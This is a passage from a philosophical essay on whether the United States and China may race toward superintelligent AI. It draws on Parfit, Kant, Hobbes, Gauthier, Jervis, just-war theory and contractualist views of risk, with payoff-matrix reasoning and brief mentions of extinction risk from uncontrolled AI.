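Nothing so far shows that self-defeat is a fault. The theory that each person should pursue their own interests also defeats itself in a prisoner's dilemma, but Parfit doesn't count this against the theory, because it is about what is rational for one person. Adams compares someone who holds the theory to an investment adviser or a coach, who doesn't promise that their advice will work equally well if your opponents follow it too.

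Parfit argues that morality is different because it is an answer to the question "How should we all act?" He considers two ways of resisting this. A parent could say that the results are unfortunate, but that neglecting one's own child is wrong and people should never do wrong. This assumes what is in dispute, that neglect would be wrong in such a case. Or the parent could accuse Parfit of judging acts by their total results, which ordinary morality was never meant to improve. Parfit replies that he judges each parent by that parent's own aim, that their own child be well, and that each has done worse by this measure, without any adding up of results. He says that if it did not matter whether people achieved such aims, morality would be "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience."

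Another argument starts from ordinary morality, and it is probably the most useful one for thinking about nations. Suppose the two parents can talk after all. The best thing either can now do for their own child is to offer a deal in which each promises to put the other's child first. Each parent's special concern for their own child therefore gives them a reason to promise not to act on that concern. Likewise, even an American official who cared only about Americans would have a reason to offer China a mutual slowdown, provided the official could trust China's promise.

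### Could each nation will that both race?

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on. Parfit writes that for Kantians "the essence of morality is the move from each to we." An American who wills that everyone act on the principle "I will race in order to advance my country" wills that China race too. The United States would then get 2, when it would get 3 if both countries held back, so a rational American could not will this. A rational Chinese citizen could not will it either.

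Kant's test is harder to pass than Hare's requirement of universalizability. To satisfy Hare, an American who claims that the United States may race only has to accept that China may race too, just as Kalin's chess player can admit that the opponent ought to move the bishop while hoping that they don't. This defense fails against Kant, because you have to be able to will that the other side act on your principle, not just tolerate it. A chess player passes easily because they want a game in which both players try to win, but a government passes only if it could want the race itself.

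The result depends heavily on how one words the principle. Parfit could not rationally will that everybody practice medicine, or that nobody do so, yet there is nothing wrong with being a doctor. An American who fails the test with "I will race" might pass it with "I will serve my country within the limits of justice", and then race anyway. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, holds that Kant's formula needs two revisions, and that it then succeeds only because it supports rule consequentialism, roughly the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. A nationalist who relied on the revised formula would be far from defending loyalty for its own sake, and close to Goodin's view that national responsibilities are a useful division of labor that people can redraw when it works badly.

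The test is also easier for the powerful to pass. Kant thought people could not will a world where nobody helps strangers in distress. Parfit points out that the rich and powerful could will it, since they have bodyguards and attendants. Similarly, a country sure of winning an AI race safely could will that everybody race. Some Kantians would respond by making the powerful choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position. Parfit thinks this may be a fair requirement of moral reasoning, but says he can't use it in his own argument, which addresses people who already hold a moral view and know where they stand. With the payoffs in the table, both countries can see without the veil that mutual racing is bad for them.

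### Whether the failure is only practical

A natural response to the fishermen is that they need an agreement about fishing and their morality is fine as it is. Arthur Kuflik argued in 1986 that ordinary morality already contains what Parfit wants to add. According to Adams, Kuflik held that the fishermen plainly ought to work together to limit the catch if they can, and that it would be unfair for any of them to let his children profit from the others' restraint. Parfit granted this the same year. In *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, Hammerton (2020) also lists Bart Gruzalski, Lanning Sowden and Kieran Setiya among the critics who think Parfit's revisions are unnecessary because the rules or assumptions of ordinary morality already keep it from defeating itself.

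Kuflik's reply works as a defense of ordinary morality, but it does little to support a government that wants to race. If he is right, the permission to favor one's own people has always come with an obligation to seek joint limits where everybody would otherwise lose. An American who claims the permission must also accept the obligation. Kuflik and Parfit disagree about whether this obligation is new, but both of their views imply that the two governments should negotiate.

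Parfit also considers practical remedies. A state can tax people who would otherwise not pay their share, or punish soldiers who run away. But there is no government to do this among nations, and he mentions the spread of nuclear weapons as a problem that may be hard to solve for that reason. He thinks a political solution in such cases may never come about unless some people do their part for moral reasons, such as wanting to keep their promises or disliking free-riding on other people's restraint. So "treaties, not a new morality" is at best a partial answer, because unless inspections and penalties remove the advantage of cheating, a treaty depends on somebody keeping it when they would gain by breaking it.

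### Critics who reject or limit the test

Adams doubts that Parfit has shown ordinary morality to be self-defeating, and he doubts that it would matter much if he had. He thinks cases where everyone loses are much rarer than Parfit supposes. When people all favor their own, some families or nations usually come out ahead and others behind, and then Parfit's argument doesn't apply. Where everybody does gain from cooperation, Adams says, nobody can reasonably feel betrayed by a protector who cooperated. This point makes restraint easier for a nationalist to accept, because American voters would have no good complaint against a president who gave up a race that was going to leave them worse off.

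Gruzalski (1986), in *Parfit's unified theory of morality*, concludes that Parfit's argument fails wherever morality is a matter of rights or of following rules, or where the goods we owe to our own people are comparative. Comparative goods are common in national rivalry. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each want only to be ahead of the other. If both countries race, their order may stay the same, so neither does worse by its own standard than if both had held back, even if the race badly damages both.

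Parfit's argument that shared partiality is self-defeating therefore applies to a government that cares about its people's lives, but not to one that cares only about rank. The usual grounds for national partiality give little support to pursuing rank for its own sake, so a government that cares only about rank has lost most of its justification for favoring its own country.

Adams also objects to Parfit's picture of moral aims. Suppose a doctor does her best for the patient in front of her, although this prevents her from earning the money for equipment that would do more for future patients. Her aim is to treat this patient, not to bring about the outcome "that I do the most for my patients over my career." If moral aims are like hers, they don't fail when acting on them doesn't produce the best results overall. This seems right about some duties, such as the duty not to lie. It fits protection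 from an AI disaster less well, because an official who wants Americans to be safe should not mind who makes them safe. Parfit makes the same point about a parent who insists on rescuing a child personally when somebody else has a better chance of succeeding.

Adams's criticism of the idea of a "collective code" is more damaging. Parfit judges a morality by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly. Adams calls this "an implausibly romantic constraint", since nobody expects perfect compliance. He finds it more reasonable to require that a morality be fit for public adoption, so that people can teach it and encourage one another to live by it. Teaching a morality may have very different results from perfect obedience to it. This objection is hard to answer for a population of millions, but it is weaker for two governments, because only two parties then have to comply. The White House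 has also said that it will encourage other nations to put their own interests first. It is therefore offering the principle for public adoption, so it is fair to judge the principle by what happens when governments adopt it.

Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, goes further than Adams, arguing that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory of what people ought to do. He imagines the founding of a utopian commune. One member proposes a plan, P, and another shows that everyone would do much better if they all followed a different plan. The proposer agrees but still says that each of them ought to follow P, which doesn't impress the other members. Fullhart thinks that a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide people's choices and serve as a standard for criticizing them. But the members of the commune were choosing how to live together,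 which gave them good reason to prefer the other plan. Two governments that want a principle both can live by are in much the same position.

A nationalist could also resist by distinguishing what the two countries ought to do together from what each ought to do individually. Dietz's *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity* argues that a group can have an obligation even when a member with special reasons of their own ought not to do their part. The nationalist could then say that the United States and China together ought to hold back, but that the American government ought not to, because of its ties to Americans. This position is coherent but uncomfortable when the group has only two members, because if both have such reasons, nobody is left to do what the group ought to do.

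Preston-Roedder (2014) holds in *A Better World* that self-defeat is a serious objection to a morality if morality is concerned with cases of the kind in question and some revision would remove the problem. He thinks both conditions hold for the fishermen. Parfit's revisions would remove the problem for nations, so anyone who rejects the objection there would have to deny that morality has anything to do with rivalry between states. Some political realists might deny this, but the White House could not easily do so, because it has described nations putting themselves first as "natural and just", which is a moral claim.

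Hammerton considers the complaint that Parfit's revisions are ad hoc, made only to cover the cases where the theory fails. He replies that ordinary morality is already a complicated set of principles, and that a small change to meet a serious objection is legitimate. Like Parfit, he also thinks the revisions correct a real error, which is to look at each person's act separately and ignore what people do together. He notes that the philosopher Frank Jackson has disputed whether this is an error. If Kuflik and the others are right that ordinary morality already has the rules it needs, no revision is necessary.

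Another case favors repairing national partiality over rejecting it. In *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, Semrau and Forcehimes raise a problem very like Parfit's, with an example that Hammerton retells. Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that would prevent one killing if they took it themselves, or two if they gave it to the other. If the rule "do not kill" requires each to minimize their own killings, both treat themselves and each kills two children. If they had treated each other, each would have killed only one. Nobody concludes from this that killing is permissible. If self-defeat in an odd case doesn't refute the rule against killing, it can't refute national partiality either. At most, it shows that partiality needs an exception.

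### Does the argument reach a mere permission?

Parfit's argument concerns moral requirements, not the permissions that nations claim in the symmetry problem. If the United States and China both hold back, they reach the better outcome without violating a bare permission to race.

Semrau and Forcehimes propose that a moral theory must never make possible a case in which everyone acts impermissibly and each has more reason to prefer the result to what would have happened if everyone had acted permissibly. If each nation has a duty to race, holding back is impermissible. Yet if both hold back, each gets 3, whereas each would get 2 if both raced, so the duty fails the test. If each nation has only a permission to race, holding back is permissible too. The better outcome then does not require anyone to act wrongly, so the permission passes.

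In Fullhart's terms, such a permission is only *possibly* self-defeating, because the two countries can comply with it in ways that go badly or well. This resembles the fault Parfit calls indeterminacy, which he considers less serious.

A critic can fairly answer that this judges permissions too leniently. If the fishing village repeals every duty to fish and declares that each family may take whatever it likes, the lake will be just as empty in ten years. The critic concludes that we should judge a permission by what happens when everyone who has it uses it.

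This view is too strict as it stands. Everyone is permitted to have no children, and everyone is permitted to become a dentist, though the results would be terrible if everyone did either. We keep these permissions because most people won't use them that way, and a permission should be judged by how people are likely to use it. Few people feel any pressure to become dentists, but with the payoffs in the table, each government gains by racing whatever its rival does. A government that cares about its country and believes these payoffs will probably race if it thinks it is permitted to, and its rival will probably do the same, so the permission would have much the same effect as a duty to race.

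Taking a permission away also has a drawback. Preston-Roedder draws on Michael Slote's idea of moral autonomy, the freedom to choose among different ways of living without doing wrong. If we always had to do whatever was best for the world, we would have hardly any such freedom, and Preston-Roedder finds it plausible that this freedom is valuable in itself. Its value gives an engineer some claim to choose between working for her country's AI program and doing something else, but it gives a government a much weaker claim, because a government has no life of its own to shape. Even for individuals, Preston-Roedder suggests that the best arrangement may be a limited freedom, such as a requirement to give a third of one's spare income to the world's poorest people and permission to spend the rest as one likes.

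The likely use of the permission therefore counts only against claiming it without limits. Parfit's revisions would apply only where two nations would both end up worse off if both put themselves first. An American company would still be free to build a better medical system for American patients.

### If leaders have a duty

National leaders may have an obligation to favor their own citizens, not merely a permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* includes fellow citizens among the people to whom common-sense morality assigns special obligations, and Parfit's list includes "those whom we represent". An engineer in California can choose not to help her country win, but a president who chose not to protect Americans' safety would be neglecting the job.

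If leaders do have such a duty, Parfit's argument fully applies to them. Two presidents who each did their duty by racing would leave both peoples with 2 when they could have had 3, and neither could excuse the result by saying that nobody was obliged to race. Either the duty needs an exception for such cases, as Parfit thinks, or it already contains one, as Kuflik thinks.

The duty also gives leaders a reason to look for a way out of the dilemma. The two parents were trapped because they couldn't talk, but governments can. If a joint promise to hold back would serve Americans better than a race, a president who must put Americans first has to seek it. The same holds for a Chinese leader who must put the Chinese first. Talking isn't enough, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma does better by breaking its promise, and Parfit says such promises are pointless among people who can't trust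 one another to keep them. But a president can't know that no trustworthy agreement is available without looking for one, so the duty to put Americans first gives the president a reason to try negotiating before racing.

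## The view that the permission depends on what the rival does

If a president looked for a trustworthy agreement and could not find one, that would change what the president may do, according to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, author of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes's reasoning leads to a position between the two already described, that a nation may put itself first but must accept restraint once its rival is willing to do the same.

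### Hobbes's second law

In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes defines a right as a liberty "to do, or to forbear", which makes it a permission. He thinks that where there is no government, people may do whatever they judge will keep them alive. Everyone therefore has a right to everything, "even to one another's body", and as long as they all have this right, nobody is safe, however strong or clever.

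Hobbes concludes that people have reason to give up the right together, not that they never had it. His first law of nature is to seek peace, but where there is no hope of peace, people keep their right to use every advantage of war. His second law is that a person should be willing, "when others are so too", to lay down the right to all things, and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give it up alone, because he would only "expose himself to prey".

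Parfit's revisions are conditional in the same way, but Hobbes argues from self-preservation, so his conclusion applies even to a government that cares only about its own citizens.

A threatened party still has obligations under this condition. In the next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes says that the laws of nature always oblige people to want them to take effect, but oblige people to act on them only where there is security. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would be ruined. But someone who has enough security and still breaks the laws "seeketh not Peace, but War". A nation whose rival is racing is therefore excused from restraint, but it still owes what Hobbes calls "an unfeigned and constant endeavour" toward restraint.

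In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, Hobbes describes kings as standing "in the state and posture of Gladiators", with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. He found this more bearable than life without government, because the rulers' vigilance protects their subjects' work. This standoff would be much less bearable if the weapons endangered the people they were supposed to protect, as a rushed and badly controlled AI system might. Nations would then have nearly as much reason to give up some of their liberty as individuals without a government do.

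### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he benefits, especially if the gain would let him disregard "the power of other men". Such a gain closely resembles a decisive strategic advantage. Hobbes replies that nobody survives without allies, and that allies would keep someone known to break promises only by mistake. He adds that a person who seizes power this way can't reasonably expect to succeed, and teaches others to try the same. The reply about allies is weaker against a government that expects AI to make allies unnecessary, although that government would be risking a great deal on a forecast.

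The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the Fool a more modern answer. In a Tanner Lecture, he described his aim as developing moral theory "as part of the theory of rational choice". He hoped to show that people who care only about their own aims still have reason to accept moral limits. His main idea, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is constrained maximization. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves her aims at the time. A constrained maximizer is "conditionally disposed to co-operate" (quoted in MacIntosh, *Two Gauthiers?*, 1989) in ways that would be fair and nearly optimal if everyone followed them. She cooperates when she can expect to benefit, which usually means with people who share her disposition, and she doesn't let others exploit her.

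The payoffs from the two-player race show why a country might want this disposition. Suppose that China will hold back only if it takes the United States for a conditional cooperator, and that it judges the United States correctly with probability *r*. Gauthier called people "translucent" when others can read them reliably but not infallibly. Suppose also that the United States can tell what China is doing, and races if China does. If the payoffs were real quantities, the United States could expect:

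- as a conditional cooperator, 3*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 + *r*;
- as a straightforward maximizer, 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 − 2*r*.

The cooperator does better when *r* is above two-thirds. That threshold would be higher if the United States sometimes mistook a racing China for a cooperative one. Mintoff accordingly puts two conditions on Gauthier's argument: the others must be sufficiently disposed to cooperate, and everyone must know enough about everyone else's disposition.

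MacIntosh finds a gap in this argument. Suppose the United States is disposed to slow down if China does, and China trusts it and slows down first. The disposition has then served its purpose, and the United States should now drop it, by the same reasoning that led it to adopt it. If some mechanism prevents this, MacIntosh says, the cooperation is neither voluntary nor fully rational. Or the United States may have come to prefer keeping its word to those who keep theirs, in which case it is doing what it most wants and nothing is constraining it. MacIntosh thinks the explanation based on preference is better.

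For two governments this matters less than it does for a theory of rationality. China needs to know that the United States will hold back, and has little reason to care whether that decision is rational. A government can both dismantle equipment that would take months to rebuild and appoint officials who dislike breaking a bargain. Neither step guarantees restraint, since equipment can be hidden and officials leave office.

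### What a nation may do in three situations

If the rival is showing restraint, the nation must show it too, even though racing would bring a payoff of 4 instead of 3. It can't justify racing by citing distrust it has always felt. Hobbes says the fear that cancels an agreement must come from "some new fact" or other new sign that the other side won't perform, because a worry that didn't stop someone from promising shouldn't stop them from performing. Discovering a hidden data center would count as such a fact, but a general suspicion of Communists or Americans would not.

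On this view, a nation may race if its rival is racing and will not stop, though racing may still be unwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent certain to race regardless. One reason is that outcomes such as human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance. If a country believed this, racing to prevent that dominance would add to what it considered the greater danger.

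Self-defense also normally has to be necessary, so a nation should first ask whether something less harmful would protect it. One possibility is deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any of the other's projects that come too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow both countries for a time, but they don't firmly recommend it, because a threat to attack data centers could end in nuclear escalation.

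The third situation, in which neither government knows what the other intends, is the hardest for this view. A government can count some of its rival's chips and read its official plans, but it can't observe whether the rival would stop if asked. Hobbes's rule covers both rivals who are willing to stop and rivals who are not, but each government has to guess which kind it faces.

### Two defenses and no aggressor

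Suppose an American official says that the United States must race because China will, and a Chinese official says that China must race because the United States will. Both officials are sincere, neither country wants to attack the other, and both officials would prefer that neither country raced. Once both countries are racing, each official is right about the other country, and each country's racing justifies the other's.

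Hobbes argues that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others, who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", can't survive for long by staying on the defensive, so they have to increase their power too, and Hobbes thinks they should be allowed to. His account includes a few real conquerors, but two governments that merely suspected each other of being conquerors would behave in much the same way.

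The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard modern analysis of the security dilemma in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states respond, and the first state may end up no safer than before. Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defense, and on whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Forts alarm the neighbors less than bombers do, because forts can't move. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and defensive preparations look just like offensive ones. A state that wants only to keep what it has must then arm much as an aggressor would.

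In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the hope of reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma. AI does badly on Jervis's test of whether defensive preparations can be told apart from offensive ones. It "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", they write, and the same data center can be used to develop both drugs and missiles.

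The answer is less clear for the balance between attack and defense. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would put the enemy's nuclear deterrent at risk. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, a country would be in less danger than it thinks if it let its rival move ahead for a while, so it has a weaker excuse for racing first.

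### Whether both sides can be in the right

Philosophers of war have long disputed a similar question. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer held that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to fight and kill each other, whichever government was right to go to war, because they threaten one another and most of them had little say in the matter. McMahan rejected this in *Killing in War* (2009). He argued that people don't lose the right not to be attacked just by posing a threat. A bank robber can't plead self-defense when he shoots a guard who has drawn a gun on him. McMahan concluded that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally act wrongly, although ignorance and pressure may excuse many of them.

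*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* places McMahan and Walzer on opposite sides of a larger disagreement. McMahan judges war by the same principles that govern violence between individuals. Walzer thinks war has its own moral rules, and that political communities matter in ways that can't be reduced to their members.

Walzer treats soldiers on opposing sides as moral equals, but this does not show that both nations may race, because he judges governments separately and treats aggression as the wrong that justifies fighting back. An engineer at an AI laboratory could perhaps claim a soldier's equality with a counterpart abroad, but a president who ordered the race could not. If a government needs an aggressor to justify defending itself, neither government has that justification in a race without one.

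For McMahan, the issue would be who is responsible for the threat. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* describes a case in which Alex trespasses on Vincent's land and Vincent shoves him. Alex then lunges with a knife, and Vincent may now kill him if there is no other way to survive. Although the violence escalates, we know Vincent is the defender because the conflict began with Alex's trespass.

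Imagine two neighbors who each hear a noise at night, step into an unlit hallway with a gun, and see an armed figure. If both shoot, most of us would excuse them, meaning that they acted wrongly but aren't to blame. That is different from saying they were permitted to shoot. The excuse would be weaker if either could safely have called out first. Governments usually have much more time to check than the neighbors did, so their excuse would usually be weaker too.

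What each nation fears losing also matters. A country that lost the AI race might keep its people alive and prosperous but no longer govern itself. The philosopher David Rodin thinks that political independence alone isn't worth killing for, and that an army therefore should not use lethal force against a bloodless invasion. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* argues against Rodin that a state may prefer its own self-determination as such, because otherwise it would have to give in to any invader who left its people no worse off. If that is right, fear of domination can justify some defensive measures even when nobody expects a massacre. The fear would still have to be reasonable, which again raises the question of what the rival would actually do.

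### Whether the rival would race anyway

Against the two officials, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race, and that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to do so. A country that races because it expects an opponent to race may cause the opponent to do so, by convincing it that racing is the only protection or that mutual restraint is hopeless. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing for superintelligence, but they similarly worry that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

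If China is racing only because the United States is, the fact that China is racing can't settle what the United States may do. So the American official needs to know whether China would race even if the United States visibly held back. If it would, the American justification for racing rests on something other than America's own conduct.

The same payoffs determine how much influence a country would need. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back if the United States does, and *q* the chance that China holds back even if the United States races. The United States can expect a payoff of 3*p* if it holds back and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*, if it races. Holding back is therefore better when 3*p* is greater than 2 + 2*q*.

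If *q*, the chance that China holds back while America races, is one in five, then *p*, the chance that China holds back if America does, must be above four in five for restraint to be the better choice. If *q* is one in two, no amount of American influence is enough, because the United States gains so much by racing while China holds back. And if American conduct makes no difference, so that *p* equals *q*, racing is always better, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore has force, but with these payoffs it supports restraint only if the rival is quite responsive. The rival also needs time to respond and a way to see the restraint. China could see America slow its construction of data centers, for example, but not a slowdown inside a secret laboratory.

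### Offering terms, signaling and allowing checks

A government that claims permission to race because its rival is unwilling to stop should make some effort to find out whether that is true. Hobbes's standard of "unfeigned and constant endeavour" is fairly demanding if taken seriously.

To claim the permission, a nation would have to offer terms that its rival could accept. Hobbes says that people who make peace may not keep any right that they wouldn't let everyone else keep. Gauthier's conclusion is limited in a similar way. As McClennen (2009) summarizes it in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, it is rational under certain conditions to be disposed to follow a *fair* cooperative scheme. An American proposal that China stop training its largest models while American companies carried on would fail both tests, so China's refusal would not show whether it was willing to stop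 on fair terms.

The government would also have to signal that it is sincere, since a country that planned to race would make the same friendly speeches. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence. This makes the research easy to share, but sharing it is a rather weak signal, because a country that was racing would have the same reason to do it. Postponing a large training run would be more convincing but would require a greater sacrifice.

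Claims about what the rival is doing also need to be checked. Hobbes says that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, and that when two parties dispute a fact, a judge who can believe neither over the other has to rely on a third. A government that says its rival is racing and it is only keeping up is judging its own cause. It should let somebody else check that claim, at home as well as abroad.

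Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that inspectors may learn secrets. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to find than a giant data center. Inspections may therefore give less security in ten years than they would now, which is a reason to begin them early.

### The loss falls on whoever waits

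A critic will say that this is easy to recommend to somebody else. If the United States holds back and has misjudged China, it gets 0, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lose only what other people also lose. Hobbes seems to agree. He writes that where there is no common power to enforce a bargain, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". No such power stands over the United States and China, so his warning, taken literally, would excuse each of them from ever going first.

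But a country can go first in small steps, such as delaying one training run by a month or opening one data center to inspectors, and see what its rival does. If the rival cheats, the country has lost a month. Hobbes says that no one is bound to make himself prey, and a month's delay is unlikely to make prey of a country with a large AI industry and nuclear weapons. The critic also ignores the mistake of distrusting a rival that would have held back. If China was ready to hold back and the United States raced because it thought otherwise, both get 2 where they could have had 3, and half of that loss falls on people in China, whose government was willing to stop.

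Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI and national security, proposed in 2024 that the United States avoid the danger of waiting by competing hard to stay ahead and then, if necessary, giving up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan seems to assume that China won't start a preventive war before then, and that the United States will care about safety once it is ahead. The plan also faces a security dilemma, because to China, a lead that the United States intends to use for safety looks the same as one it intends to use for domination.

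How risky it is for a country to wait depends on how quickly its rival could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would happen quickly, because a country might need to be many steps ahead, and its rival could catch up by stealing its models. They admit that their reasons aren't conclusive. If a rival could secretly go from level to unbeatable in a few weeks, even a month's delay might be fatal. Hobbes's exception would then release both nations from the duty to hold back, even though each might have been willing to stop.

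## The view that neither nation may put outsiders at risk

Where Hobbes's exception applies, it releases the United States and China only from a duty to each other. Most of the world's eight billion people live in neither country and threaten neither government. If Brazil gave up AI research, neither government would feel safer, yet Brazilians could die along with Americans and Chinese if a rushed system escaped human control. People who object to the race on outsiders' behalf can accept that both nations may favor themselves, but they deny that this permits either nation to endanger people who have no part in the rivalry.

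### Giving, rescuing and harming

McMahan thinks the limits of partiality depend partly on whether people are giving benefits, preventing harm or causing it. People may be most partial when giving benefits. A parent may buy their own child an expensive present even if the money would do more good as toys for poorer children. Some partiality is still allowed when people prevent harm, and most of us think a parent who can't save everyone may save their own child rather than two strangers. But special relationships count for less when people cause harm. A parent may not kill an innocent child for organs, even to save two children of their own. McMahan expects the limits to be stricter for nations, because shared nationality is a weaker basis for partiality than family.

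Defenders of national loyalty accept much of this. In *And Who is My Neighbour?*, Miller holds that we owe some duties to compatriots and foreigners alike, and that most of these are duties not to cause harm. The harms he lists include killing and injuring people, destroying the environment they live on, and imposing political authority on them without their consent. A race that ended in disaster would do several of these things to Brazilians, and a race that ended in one country's dominance might let that country impose its authority on them.

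But racing isn't much like the organ case. The parent in that case kills a child on purpose and needs the child dead. Neither government wants to hurt Brazilians or would gain from it, and racing imposes a risk on them. McMahan's examples show that partiality weakens when we cause harm, but they don't establish how much risk to outsiders is too much.

### Where nationality counts

Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that some relationships justify favoritism only for certain goods and in certain settings. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Sarah Stroud, the cellist in your quintet can't afford a new bow. Because you play together, you might be permitted to buy her one with money that would otherwise go to famine relief. Playing together would not justify giving her that money for something unrelated to the quintet. A parent's concern for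 a child is not limited in this way.

Davis thinks nationality works more like the quintet, although it covers far more, including safety, health and education. Suppose a plane crashes on a remote island, with survivors from many countries. Davis thinks a survivor who finds food has no special reason to share it with a compatriot, because nationality has nothing to do with their predicament. If a navy ship arrives with room for only some of them, its crew may take their fellow citizens, since a navy is an institution that citizens share, but the crew of a fishing boat from the same country should take whoever most needs help.

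This helps explain why Miller, in a remark Davis quotes, says he would not divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill a compatriot to one where it would kill a foreigner. Davis can agree, because the trolley, like the plane crash, has nothing to do with anyone's country. He thinks war is different, since an enemy threatens a people's shared institutions and often attacks them because of their nationality.

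A government that races because it fears Chinese domination can use this argument, since domination would threaten Americans as Americans. A company that races for revenue is more like the fishing boat, whatever the company's nationality. Losing control of AI would endanger people regardless of nationality, so Americans and Brazilians facing that danger are like survivors of the same crash. The navy example also concerns only whom to rescue, and nobody thinks the ship may run down a raft of foreigners to reach its own citizens sooner. Davis says that showing nationality matters in war doesn't show that it matters enough to justify seriously harming outsiders.

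### Could outsiders reasonably object?

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a test that deals more directly with risk. He holds that an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for general behavior that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two constraints on what counts as reasonable. Objections must come from single individuals, so people can't add their small complaints together. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. We may not kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has an objection nearly as strong as his.

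Followers of Scanlon disagree about how to treat risks, and Endörfer illustrates the dispute with a case about air travel. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from a passing airplane. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be injured. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's position beforehand and discount the injury by how unlikely it is, which makes flying permissible. *Ex post* contractualists reply that somebody is almost certain to end up like Jeb and that this person's injury should count in full, which would make flying impermissible. Critics think the *ex post* view would forbid far too much of ordinary life.

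People outside the AI race are in something like Jeb's position, except that falling debris hits only a few people, while a runaway AI might kill everyone or no one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of it killing everyone is one in fifty. Each Brazilian then has a one-in-fifty chance of dying, and the chance that *any* Brazilian dies is also one in fifty. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable only if at least one person is almost sure to suffer it, and he allows that below this level even *ex post* contractualists may discount a harm by its improbability. Oddly, then, the *ex post* version, which would ban airplanes, may have no special objection to a gamble with the whole human race.

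The *ex ante* version gives outsiders a stronger case. A one-in-fifty chance of death is 20,000 times Jeb's chance of losing an arm. One American could complain that a principle forbidding both countries to race would make her wait longer for new medicines and lose the chance to live in the dominant country, but it would also spare her the same one-in-fifty risk. She could not object that China would dominate, because the principle would bind China too, and her complaint is no stronger because there are more than 300 million Americans. The best objection would come from someone with a fatal illness that faster progress might cure in time. If the risk were one in fifty million, that patient might well have a stronger complaint than an outsider.

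Outsiders have a weaker case for requiring one country to hold back whatever its rival does. If the United States had to do so, each American could complain of being left exposed to China. The test therefore gives outsiders a strong claim against the race as a whole and a claim that each government should seek joint restraint, but a less certain claim that either should stop alone.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who comes to a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody whether they accept the risk. Häggström wants democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since giving each person a veto would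 stop nearly every large project. Even democratic consent would leave most outsiders without a say, because Brazilians, for example, can't vote in American elections, and China holds no competitive national elections.

### Benefits abroad and ordinary risks

A defender of racing can point out that outsiders aren't like Jeb, who gets nothing from air travel. AI developed in California may diagnose a patient in Nairobi, and she might accept a small risk in return. This reply succeeds only if the benefits reach the people who bear the risk and the benefits depend on the race. The second condition is harder to meet. If slower and safer development would bring the patient the same diagnosis a few years later, she should weigh only the gain from getting it sooner against the added danger.

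A country racing for a lead may also be reluctant to share what it finds. Miller thinks countries have a duty to let others benefit from their science and technology when doing so is almost no burden to them, and that refusing in order to keep a relative advantage would be illiberal. If he is right, racing countries already owe outsiders some of the benefits they offer, and offering those benefits doesn't give them permission to put anyone in danger.

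Another reply is that every major technology endangers somebody. Häggström agrees that nobody can eliminate risk, and he wouldn't mind a traffic maneuver that was far less likely to kill him than crossing a street. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Aaronson's freedom to accept a risk for himself also doesn't extend to accepting it for a stranger in Nairobi.

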